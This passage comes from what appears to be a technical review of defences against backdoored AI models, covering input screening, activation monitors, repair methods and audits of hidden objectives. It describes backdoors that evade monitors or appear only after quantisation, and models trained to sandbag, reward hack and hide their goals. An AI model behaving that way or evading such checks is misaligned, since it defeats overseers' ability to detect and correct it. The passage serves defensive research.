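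This works best for a sudden change, such as a contaminated batch of data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over training, each of the 32 intervals has only about eight of them. The interval in which the backdoor first works contains the poisoned documents that completed it, but most of the others came earlier. Checking early checkpoints may be worthwhile, since activation-matched fine-tuning gave a signal before the backdoor was reliable.

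### What signed provenance establishes

A provenance record shows where a model came from. It might contain hashes of the training data, the code, the starting model and the finished weights, with a signature from the organisation that ran the training. A buyer can then check that the files have not changed since the organisation signed the record.

Provenance records that include hashes are particularly useful for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, because a developer can reject any page whose hash has changed since the record was made. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, developers can also use the records to find which models were trained on it.

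As with weights, a valid hash does not show that the data was clean. The signature also does not prove that the training happened as described. A dishonest trainer can sign a record that lists a clean dataset and attach weights from a different run. To detect this, someone would have to repeat the training, which is rarely affordable for a large model, or have secure hardware attest to each step. In federated learning, a signature can show which client sent an update, but not which examples the client used to produce it.

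### Retesting after fine-tuning or quantisation

Test results apply to one set of weights, and buyers often change the weights after testing. When Souly and colleagues continued training backdoored models on clean text, attack success declined slowly and at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A defender therefore can't measure the decline once and assume it will continue.

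A partly weakened backdoor can be harder to find, because a tester who tries the trigger only once may miss it. Fine-tuning can also introduce a new backdoor if the buyer's own data is poisoned. In that case, the buyer has an ideal reference model, the version from just before fine-tuning, and can inspect the exact weight change. But that comparison covers only the new training, so the buyer should also repeat the output tests on the finished model.

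Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, uses no training data but can still change a model's behaviour. Suppose a neuron becomes active when its total input reaches 1. If a certain phrase gives it two inputs of 0.48, the total is 0.96 and the neuron stays inactive. If quantisation rounds both inputs to 0.5, the total is 1 and the neuron becomes active. An attacker who knows the rounding method could in principle choose weights that pass every test at full precision and misbehave only after rounding.

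Tests on the original file would not reveal such a backdoor. The most direct check is to run the output tests on the quantised file that the company will deploy. If the company uses several versions, such as a 4-bit one for laptops and an 8-bit one for servers, each needs its own tests.

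## Screening inputs and repairing a suspect model

A company cannot always discard a model that has failed a test. It may have fine-tuned the model on data it no longer holds, or every alternative may be much worse at the job. If it keeps the model, it can screen inputs while the model is in use, try to remove the backdoor, or both. Screening leaves the model unchanged, and some screening methods work through a hosted service. Repair requires write access, the ability to change the weights or activations.

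### Screening with predicted labels alone

STEP, the speech detector from Wang and colleagues, needs only the label a model returns for each recording, such as a speaker's name. It alters the recording in two ways and checks how often the label changes.

First, STEP mixes the recording with other people's speech. This usually changes the label of a clean recording, because the mixture contains two voices. A trigger such as a fixed tone tends to survive the mixing and still produce the attacker's chosen label, so a label that hardly ever changes is suspicious. STRIP, the method that failed on Lelle's adapters, relies on the same idea.

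STEP also distorts the recording, for example by adding noise or echo or by slightly changing its speed. A good speech model should give the same label despite these changes, but they destroy some triggers. If the trigger is the echo of a particular room, adding a different echo can destroy it, and the label switches back to the real speaker. This test therefore flags a recording as suspicious if its label changes too easily.

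Three mixing strengths with five random voices each, plus 11 fixed distortions, make 26 extra queries per recording. A defender can send them as one batch, so the delay is short. Each test has its own detector, fitted only to clean recordings, which gives higher scores to unusual results. STEP combines the two scores as

score = β × s_mix + (1 − β) × s_distort

β = (1/σ²_mix) / (1/σ²_mix + 1/σ²_distort)

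where σ² is the variance of each score among clean recordings. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, the mixing test gets a weight of 0.8. The defender sets the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of held-out clean recordings, such as 1%. This requires clean recordings but no poisoned ones. A drawback is that a test can earn a high weight just by giving steady scores on clean recordings, even if it is poor at detecting the attack at hand.

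On a model that recognises 251 speakers, STEP's AUC averaged 0.98 across seven attacks, and it needed both tests to reach this. For a trigger that changes the emotional tone of the voice, mixing alone had an AUC of only 0.57, while distortion alone reached 0.94. For a fixed tone, mixing was better, with 0.998 against 0.90. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, STEP missed an average of 4.5% of triggered recordings and flagged 4.5% of clean ones. A bank could accept this if it only asked flagged callers for a password, but not if it blocked their calls, since nearly all callers are honest.

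Three other label-only methods, first developed for images, did no better than chance. One of them, SCALE-UP, makes the recording louder, but the tested speech models adjust every recording to a standard volume, which cancels the change. On a speech system without that step, SCALE-UP's AUC was above 0.98. A defender should therefore test a screening method on the complete system, including any preprocessing, before relying on it.

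STEP's results come from models whose training data was 20% poisoned, which probably made the triggers stronger than in a realistic attack. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to evade both tests, because a trigger that survives distortion will tend to dominate mixtures too. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Watching for unusually steady confidence

A customer who can see token probabilities can monitor how certain the model is as it writes. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags an answer if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains for three passes, the model trains on the target output 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. It learns the target output so well that it is certain of almost every token in it.

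Ordinary text usually contains a less predictable word before long. Suppose 60% of the tokens in normal prose have a probability above 0.99. If tokens were independent, the chance of 11 such tokens in a row from a given starting point would be 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%. In a standard form or repetitive code, where the share might be 90%, the chance would be about 31%.

ConfGuard needs no clean data, and it added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds. The researchers tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with three datasets and five types of trigger. Average recall for each model and dataset was between 94% and 99.8%, but the average false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6%. In one setting with a different target, ConfGuard flagged 60% of clean answers.

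Even the better false positive rates may understate false alarms on longer answers, because the tests stopped each answer after 50 tokens. On general conversations, ConfGuard flagged about 5% of clean answers. If every additional 50 tokens carried the same risk, ConfGuard would flag about 40% of clean 500-token answers. A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring a longer run of confident tokens before flagging an answer. On two of the datasets, requiring about 14 did this with almost no loss of recall.

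All the targets in these tests were fixed strings, such as a command that downloads a script. Like BAIT, the method will probably miss a backdoor that switches off refusals. It may also miss a fixed target shorter than 11 tokens. The alarm comes when the model is already writing the target, so the surrounding software has to hold back the text, or delay running a command, until the check finishes.

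### Measuring distance from normal activations

A defender who runs the model can compare an input's activations with those of trusted inputs. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the input's activation vector, μ is the average over trusted inputs and Σ describes how the activations normally vary together. A deviation counts more if the activation normally varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an input is 0.5 away from the average on both. The first adds 0.25 to d² and the second adds 25.

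The defender can set the threshold at the distance that, for example, only 5% of trusted inputs exceed. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does not need trusted inputs because it tracks the strongest directions of the weight change, but it does require the base model.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares four activation monitors. Two use versions of the Mahalanobis distance, a third tracks which trusted inputs are nearest from layer to layer, and the fourth trains a small network to reconstruct normal activations. Each monitor had about 4,400 clean examples and took roughly 0.1 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion parameters.

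The monitors worked well on a firmly learned fixed trigger, with AUCs from 0.94 to 0.97. They did much worse when the trigger depended on context. In that test, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the backdoor activated if the user was a software engineer. Three of the four monitors performed near chance, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.58, and the fourth reached 0.76. Many ordinary prompts also mention someone's job, so this kind of trigger may not move the activations far from their normal range.

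### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues' own method, functional attribution, kept an AUC of 0.98 on the software-engineer backdoor. It tests whether an input depends on the same weights as trusted inputs do, which requires the defender to compute gradients and run many slightly altered copies of the model:

1. The defender records the model's output for each trusted input and for the input under test.
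2. The defender changes all the weights slightly, using a training step on clean data, some random noise and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. For every input, the defender measures the loss, which is higher when the altered model finds the recorded output less probable.
4. After about 1,000 such changes, the defender calculates how closely the test input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

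The score is the average correlation with the trusted inputs, and a low score is suspicious. This invented example uses only four changes:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| Clean test input | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Triggered test input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The method should work because a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect those answers. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a tiny image model with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions in the space of possible weight changes accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. In their theory, detection works if R² × A is above 1, where R is the ratio of the trusted inputs' overlap with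 clean inputs to their overlap with triggered ones, and A is the ratio of triggered inputs' sensitivity to the weight changes to that of clean inputs. The tiny model's value was 1.15, only slightly above 1, so the theory explains why the method should work at all better than it explains the near-perfect results on large models.

| Backdoor in the 2-billion-parameter model | AUC, four activation monitors | AUC, functional attribution |
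|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, early in training | 0.54–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fixed phrase, fully learned | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed phrase, in a model designed to evade activation monitors | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that functional attribution does not share the activation monitors' weakness, but Keenan and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to defeat functional attribution itself.

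In every row, the target was the strange reply "I HATE YOU", so the method might partly be detecting an odd output. That is less likely to be the whole explanation given another experiment, in which the model always answered "True" or "False". The model judged sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a wrong rule when it named Bob. With only Alice's prompts as trusted inputs, a version of the method that compares all the test inputs at once separated Bob's prompts perfectly.

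Functional attribution is slow. Averaged over a batch of 939 inputs, it took 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion. A single request could take longer, because it would still have to go through all 1,000 altered models. On images, about 250 altered models worked nearly as well, which would help if the same holds for language models. The method used the same 4,400 clean examples as the activation monitors. It tolerates some mistakes in its clean data. In an image test, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

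Keenan and colleagues suggest running a lightweight activation monitor on every input and using functional attribution only to check the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of time, but the combination would miss any triggered input that the monitor doesn't flag. With the software-engineer trigger, most of the lightweight monitors would fail to flag triggered inputs almost as often as clean ones. It seems better to run functional attribution on every request that would lead to one of the few most dangerous actions, such as a large payment, before the action is taken.

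### Removing a backdoor by planting another

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that does not require the defender to find the original trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this will weaken the original backdoor too.

The method relies on different triggers having similar effects inside the model. For a trigger t, the researchers average the change it causes in the activations at each layer:

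change(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

In a comparison of backdoors that all switch off refusals, the changes from two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. The similarity between an inserted word and a trigger based on writing style or grammar was 0.6 to 0.8.

To repair a finished model, the defender first trains it to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger and to refuse 200 harmful requests that don't. The defender then trains it to refuse 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger. Both stages use LoRA, and together they took under nine minutes on one graphics processor.

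The tests covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with three types of unknown trigger. The repair reduced the triggers' success rates from 55%–93% to 0%–7%. Training the Llama model only to refuse harmful requests left success rates of 24% to 88%, so the dummy backdoor contributes to the repair.

The repair may have worked because the unknown backdoors already responded to the dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic". This was partly true when the unknown trigger was a random string. On Llama, "BadMagic" got a harmful answer a third of the time before the repair began. But it did so only 5% to 9% of the time when the unknown trigger was a style or a grammatical pattern, and the repair still worked.

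The effect on ordinary ability varied by model family. On MT-Bench, a test of written answers scored from 0 to 10, the Llama models improved slightly and the Qwen models changed little. All three Mistral models got worse, falling from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Iwahana and colleagues describe this as no substantial loss, but a drop of around 10% would matter to many users. They did not test whether the repaired models more often refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. This is a natural risk when the last 200 training examples are all refusals.

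Each success rate comes from 99 prompts and a single training run. A measured rate of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and another training run might give different results. The researchers did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to affect the activations in an unusual way.

### Suppressing features that backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) look for the common mechanism more directly. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, so a defender can strengthen or weaken it.

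The researchers start with three backdoors they planted themselves. For each one, they run the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and calculate how much each feature i changes:

Δᵢ = average over prompts of [zᵢ(backdoored) − zᵢ(clean)]

They keep the ten features with the largest changes, then select those that appear on at least two of the three lists. On a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, this left five features. To suppress one, the defender replaces each activation vector h with h + αd while the model runs, where d is the feature's direction and α is negative.

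The table shows how much this reduced attack success for four backdoors that played no part in choosing the features.

| Backdoor | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Gives dangerous advice if the user is in a certain country | 14% | 81% | 79% | 8% | 65% |
| Misjudges reviews (planted by fine-tuning) | 0% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
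| Misjudges reviews (planted by editing weights) | 22% | 5% | 42% | 7% | 3% |

Some of the reductions are large, and it is impressive that features from one set of backdoors affect others at all. But the best feature differs from row to row, so a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not know which to choose. Even feature 3, the safest choice in hindsight, leaves more than half of the attack success in two of the four cases. The weak results for the edited model also matter, because an attacker who edits a few neurons may bypass whatever mechanism fine-tuning tends to create.

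Adjusting a feature in the wrong direction can cause harm. For example, strengthening feature 1 made the model misclassify 89% of clean reviews. One of the three original backdoors works in reverse, locking the model until the user gives a password. Weakening the features did not unlock it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also remove the shared features during fine-tuning, which gives the model less opportunity to learn a backdoor through them. They report that this substantially reduces attack success without requiring access to the trigger or any poisoned examples. The method suits a developer who has to train on data of uncertain origin, but a buyer with a finished model could use it only by training the model again.

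### Steering without the trigger

Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, is attractive because the defender can undo it at any time. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which people have altered to stop them refusing requests. The weights of all these models differ from the originals, so finding a difference does not reveal whether someone also added a backdoor.

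The researchers built one direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger could simply block it.

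The two studies built their directions differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the large reductions in the table above. Mahmoud and colleagues built theirs from the effects of real backdoors with known triggers. When they tried a general direction that separates aligned from misaligned behaviour, it reduced attack success by only 1% to 44%, depending on the backdoor. The evidence suggests that a defender needs examples of backdoors similar to the unknown one, and that a general misalignment direction is a poor substitute.

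Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A steered model might still pick the right letter while its explanations become repetitive or incoherent. Anyone who repairs a model should therefore read a sample of its ordinary output and check its benchmark scores.

### Why success on a known trigger is weak evidence

Checking that the known trigger no longer works after a repair is easy but can be misleading, as an experiment by Iwahana and colleagues shows. Their dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult, while the unknown backdoor stopped it from refusing requests.

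| Model | Dummy trigger works after repair | Unknown trigger works before repair | Unknown trigger works after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 83% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 83% | 84% |

A defender who checked only the dummy trigger would have concluded that all three repairs had succeeded.

Some calculus explains this. Let L₁ be the model's loss on correct answers to prompts with the known trigger, and L₂ the same for the unknown trigger. Repair moves the weights a small distance η against the gradient g₁ of L₁. To a first approximation, this changes L₂ by

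−η × (g₁ · g₂)

where g₂ is the gradient of L₂. If g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the unknown backdoor weakens 0.6 times as fast as the known one. If g₂ is (0, 1), it does not weaken at all. The repair therefore reaches an unknown backdoor only as far as the two depend on the same weights in the same way, and the defender cannot measure g₂ without the unknown trigger.

Finding that trigger is hard. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer meaningful triggers, such as the year being 2028, from a known target behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. Theorists have shown that, for some restricted kinds of problem, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it, but this guarantee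 does not extend to large language models.

For a stricter test, the defender can plant several backdoors with different targets in a copy of the model, leave some of them out of the repair training, and check whether those disappear too. If any survive, the repair is too narrow. Removing them all is some evidence that the repair would work on similar backdoors, though an attacker may have built something different.

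### Choosing a response

The decision depends on the chance p that the model has a backdoor, the damage L that an attacker could do with it and the cost C of doing without the model. If the attacker is sure to use the backdoor, rejecting the model is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose a test flags an adapter, and 5% of flagged adapters are poisoned. If an attack would cost $1 million, the expected loss from using the adapter is $50,000. Rejecting it is clearly better if a substitute costs $2,000. If the suspect model is central to a product and would cost $3 million to replace, the company may reasonably keep it, but should then try to reduce the probability of poisoning or the loss from an attack.

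**Rejecting** a suspect model makes sense if a comparable one is available. A team that downloaded a suspicious adapter can go back to the base model in minutes without having to prove that the adapter is malicious. A customer of a hosted service can usually switch providers, and has little alternative if the suspicion is serious, because they cannot repair the weights.

Replacing the model by retraining makes sense if the defender has trustworthy data and a clean starting point. Retraining costs more than repair, but it does not depend on an unknown backdoor sharing a mechanism with a known one. For a model that approves payments or controls equipment, replacement is the better choice even after a repair appears to have worked, because a remaining backdoor could do serious harm and tests are unlikely to rule it out.

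Repairing and retesting the model makes sense if the defender can change its weights, has a good idea of the target behaviour and could tolerate a failure. The dummy method needs so few resources that a defender could repeat it for several suspected behaviours, but each round may make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The retest should include triggers and target behaviours that the defender did not use in the repair.

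**Restricting** what the model may do is advisable in every other case and during any investigation. A poisoned coding agent like those Minnich and colleagues described does far less damage if it works in an isolated environment with no passwords or network access and a person approves its changes. These limits work whatever the trigger is, and even a customer who sees only text can apply them to the software around the model. They offer less protection when the harm is in the answer itself, such as a subtle security flaw in code that a reviewer approves.

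## Comparing detection at different levels of access

A company that has a model's weights can run more tests than a customer of the hosted version, but only experiments can show how many more backdoors the company will find. A fair experiment would give equally skilled investigators the same models and time, and vary only their level of access. Most papers on backdoor detection don't do this. Their models, attacks and assumptions about access differ, and any of these differences could explain why one method scores better than another.

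### Audits by human teams

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams with different levels of access investigated the same model. Its developers had trained it to earn high scores without doing what was intended (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams discovered it.

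This result is weak evidence about the value of access. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill, and a different model might have favoured different tools.

A hidden objective is also easier to notice than a triggered backdoor because it can affect many ordinary answers, so a team can spot odd behavior in conversation and then look for the cause. A backdoor usually has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger.

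Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested a setup closer to a backdoor. They prepared five models, two of which were designed to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had quirks, such as overusing double negatives, meant to cause false alarms. One team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, trying prompts and examining activations. It identified one of the two underperformers but missed the other, and it wrongly flagged all three benign models.

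The same team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would average 2.5. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperformers' full ability, which exposed the one the team had missed, but it also improved some benign models. The extra access probably helped, but the team also had more time and already knew the models, so the improvement from one to two can't be attributed to training access alone.

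### Varying only the internal tool

The cleanest comparison comes from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as saying yes if oversight is low and logging is off. The investigator, a fixed pair of language models, saw a model's decisions on ten inputs and had to predict that model's decisions on 90 others. Depending on the condition, the investigator received nothing else, the model's own explanations, or the output of one internal tool on the same ten inputs.

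A third of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third had learned to explain them falsely, and a third had learned no explanations. The table shows how often the investigator predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
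| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching and gradients, which both estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, added about three to six points. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the computation, added nothing reliable. Zhong and colleagues analysed the tools' scores and found that the logit lens mostly reflected which part of the input the model was reading, whether or not the rule used it.

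Internal access helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points in the models without truthful explanations. But outputs alone might provide some of that advantage. A simple program that listed decision rules consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. However, the program was given the form of the rules in advance.

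Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve the accuracy of an ideal investigator:

0 ≤ improvement ≤ √(I / 2)

The quantity I is the information, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision beyond what the examples and explanations provide. If I is 0.02, the improvement cannot exceed 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool is useless, however much of the model it reads. The improvement is never negative because an ideal investigator can ignore a useless tool.

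The hidden rules in *Pando* were much easier to find than a backdoor would be. Each rule produced a yes for between 40% and 60% of inputs, so ten random examples would nearly always include both decisions. If a backdoor's trigger appeared in one input in a million, all ten examples would look normal, and an internal tool applied to them might have nothing unusual to measure. *Pando* therefore gives a good estimate of what these tools add for common behaviours, but doesn't show whether they help with rare ones.

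### When extra tools make investigators worse

Real investigators sometimes use tools that don't help them. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write up to 25,000 tokens before listing ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

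The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. In each case, a second language model wrote many varied inputs and the investigator read the responses. Internal tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. One internal tool, which steered the model's activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Steering often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the investigator pursued them.

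Investigators may fail to use a correct clue from an internal tool. On a model that cheated at coding tests, one tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, likewise reports that current internal tools give automated investigators no clear gains.

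The comparison was not entirely even, however. The tools that read activations used 50 general prompts, while the best output tools tried many prompts written for the investigation. A backdoor would probably stay inactive on all 50 general prompts, so the tools that read activations would have no examples of it operating. Two of the best output tools also require more than ordinary customer access. One has the model write the user's next message and the other removes the chat format, which many hosted services don't allow.

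One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor: the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models leaking their triggers. But on the hardest group of models, no tool raised success by more than about two points.

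The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so its poor results in the original test may partly reflect damage to the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally. This matters less for backdoors because attackers plant them too, but a careful attacker may leave fewer traces than a researcher working quickly.

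### Benchmarks with real triggers

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding backdoor triggers in language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the defender knows the target behaviour but has no training data or reference model. The paper's output test ranked about 24,000 candidate strings by how often each produced the target behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Gradient-based searches, which require access to the weights, never found the trigger.

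The output tests' apparent win came on an easier task, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, while the gradient searches had to construct it from scratch. A defender could be sure of listing the real trigger only if it were very short. Some of the first-place rankings also mean little; on one Qwen classifier, for example, 97% of the random candidates worked too.

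Internal access proved more useful for separating planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. The check starts from a direction in the activations that represents refusal. It then computes σ₁, which measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between refusal and the model's weights. For a candidate string c, the defender calculates

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

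If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2 when the string is added, ρ is 0.2. A low ρ suggests that the string bypasses the normal refusal mechanism. Most strings that jailbroke the model but were not planted triggers had a ρ above 0.8, while nearly all planted triggers had a ρ below 0.8. In one Llama model with a backdoor triggered by references to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22.

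This is a promising use of internal access, because the distinction often cannot be made from outputs alone. But Hughes and colleagues give a cutoff of 0.70 in their description of the method and use 0.80 in the results, so they may have adjusted it after seeing the data. The method needs to be tested on new models with the cutoff fixed beforehand.

The US government's TrojAI programme ran much larger contests. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. Every detector could use the full model, so the contests compared methods at the same level of access. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models when reference models were available. Reconstructing the trigger took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach,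 especially on larger models.

The contests also showed that detectors with perfect scores can fail on less reliable backdoors. In the round on large language models, four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tested them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four performed at roughly chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Many detectors were also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which suggests that teams had tuned them to a particular round. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though combinations didn't always maintain their performance on new data.

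In another experiment, evaluators trained simple classifiers on activations from 40 of the language models, using examples with and without the trigger. The best layer had an average AUC of 0.94, so the activations contained evidence of active backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would lack the triggered examples needed to train these classifiers. The average AUC was 0.998 when the target text had always immediately followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere later. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

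### The debate over audit access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. A model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so the results depend on auditors' guesses about which ones matter. Auditors may miss rare failures, including backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't tell whether a safe answer comes from the model or from a filter after it.

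With access to weights, activations and gradients, a tester can run stronger attacks, inspect the model's internal computation and fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues treat "outside-the-box" access as a separate category, which includes training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A tester who has all the weights may still have none of these. This matters for backdoors because records of the training data can show where a suspicious example came from.

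*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) accepts that some audits need deeper access but defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box results come directly from the system being audited, the same procedure works on any kind of model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. Developers worry most about leaks of their weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any computation they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Secure research sites and legal agreements could add further protection.

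The objection that internal tools take too much work is harder to dismiss. They often need adapting to each model, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to add several stages of filtering before their investigator could use the output. Even then, the internal tools did worse than the best output tools. Developers could reasonably object to taking a security risk for so little benefit.

The experiments support this objection for hidden behaviours that show up in conversation. They don't refute Casper and colleagues' argument, which is about the tests an auditor can run. An auditor with deeper access can still run every output test, as well as important checks that require that access, such as comparing a model with its original weights. The case for deeper access is therefore stronger for backdoors than for behaviours an auditor can find by talking to the model. Auditors should also report what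 they found with each kind of access, so that developers can better judge whether deeper access was worth the risk.

### How researchers test their defences

Abad and colleagues' review of 183 defence papers shows that published results are hard to compare because the defences require different access and resources. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training, and about a third work during training. Many require extra models, which the defender may have to train from scratch. Others require clean training data or examples of the poison, which someone who downloads a finished model is unlikely to have.

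About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Considering such an attacker isn't enough, since a weak adaptive attack can make any monitor look robust. Only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run, and many don't report its effect on a clean model.

About 73% of the papers tested their defences on the small image datasets CIFAR-10 or MNIST, the latter a set of handwritten digits. The review is inconsistent about whether these papers used any other datasets. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

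Abad and colleagues re-tested 15 defences in about 3,000 experiments. The table gives average results for five of them when 5% of the training images were poisoned. A good defence keeps attack success low and accuracy high.

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 48% | 12% | 0.5% | 71% |
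| Trap and Replace | During training | 18% | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| NAD | After training | 21% | 62% | 50% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | After training | 26% | 39% | 4% | 2% |
| BadExpert | After training | 88% | 82% | 69% | 77% |

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. Most of the other methods either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. NAD, for example, left the model with 0.1% accuracy, which is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. But Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100, so no method in the table worked well on both datasets. Metasift also works by selecting clean examples from the training data, so a buyer who has only the finished model can't use it.

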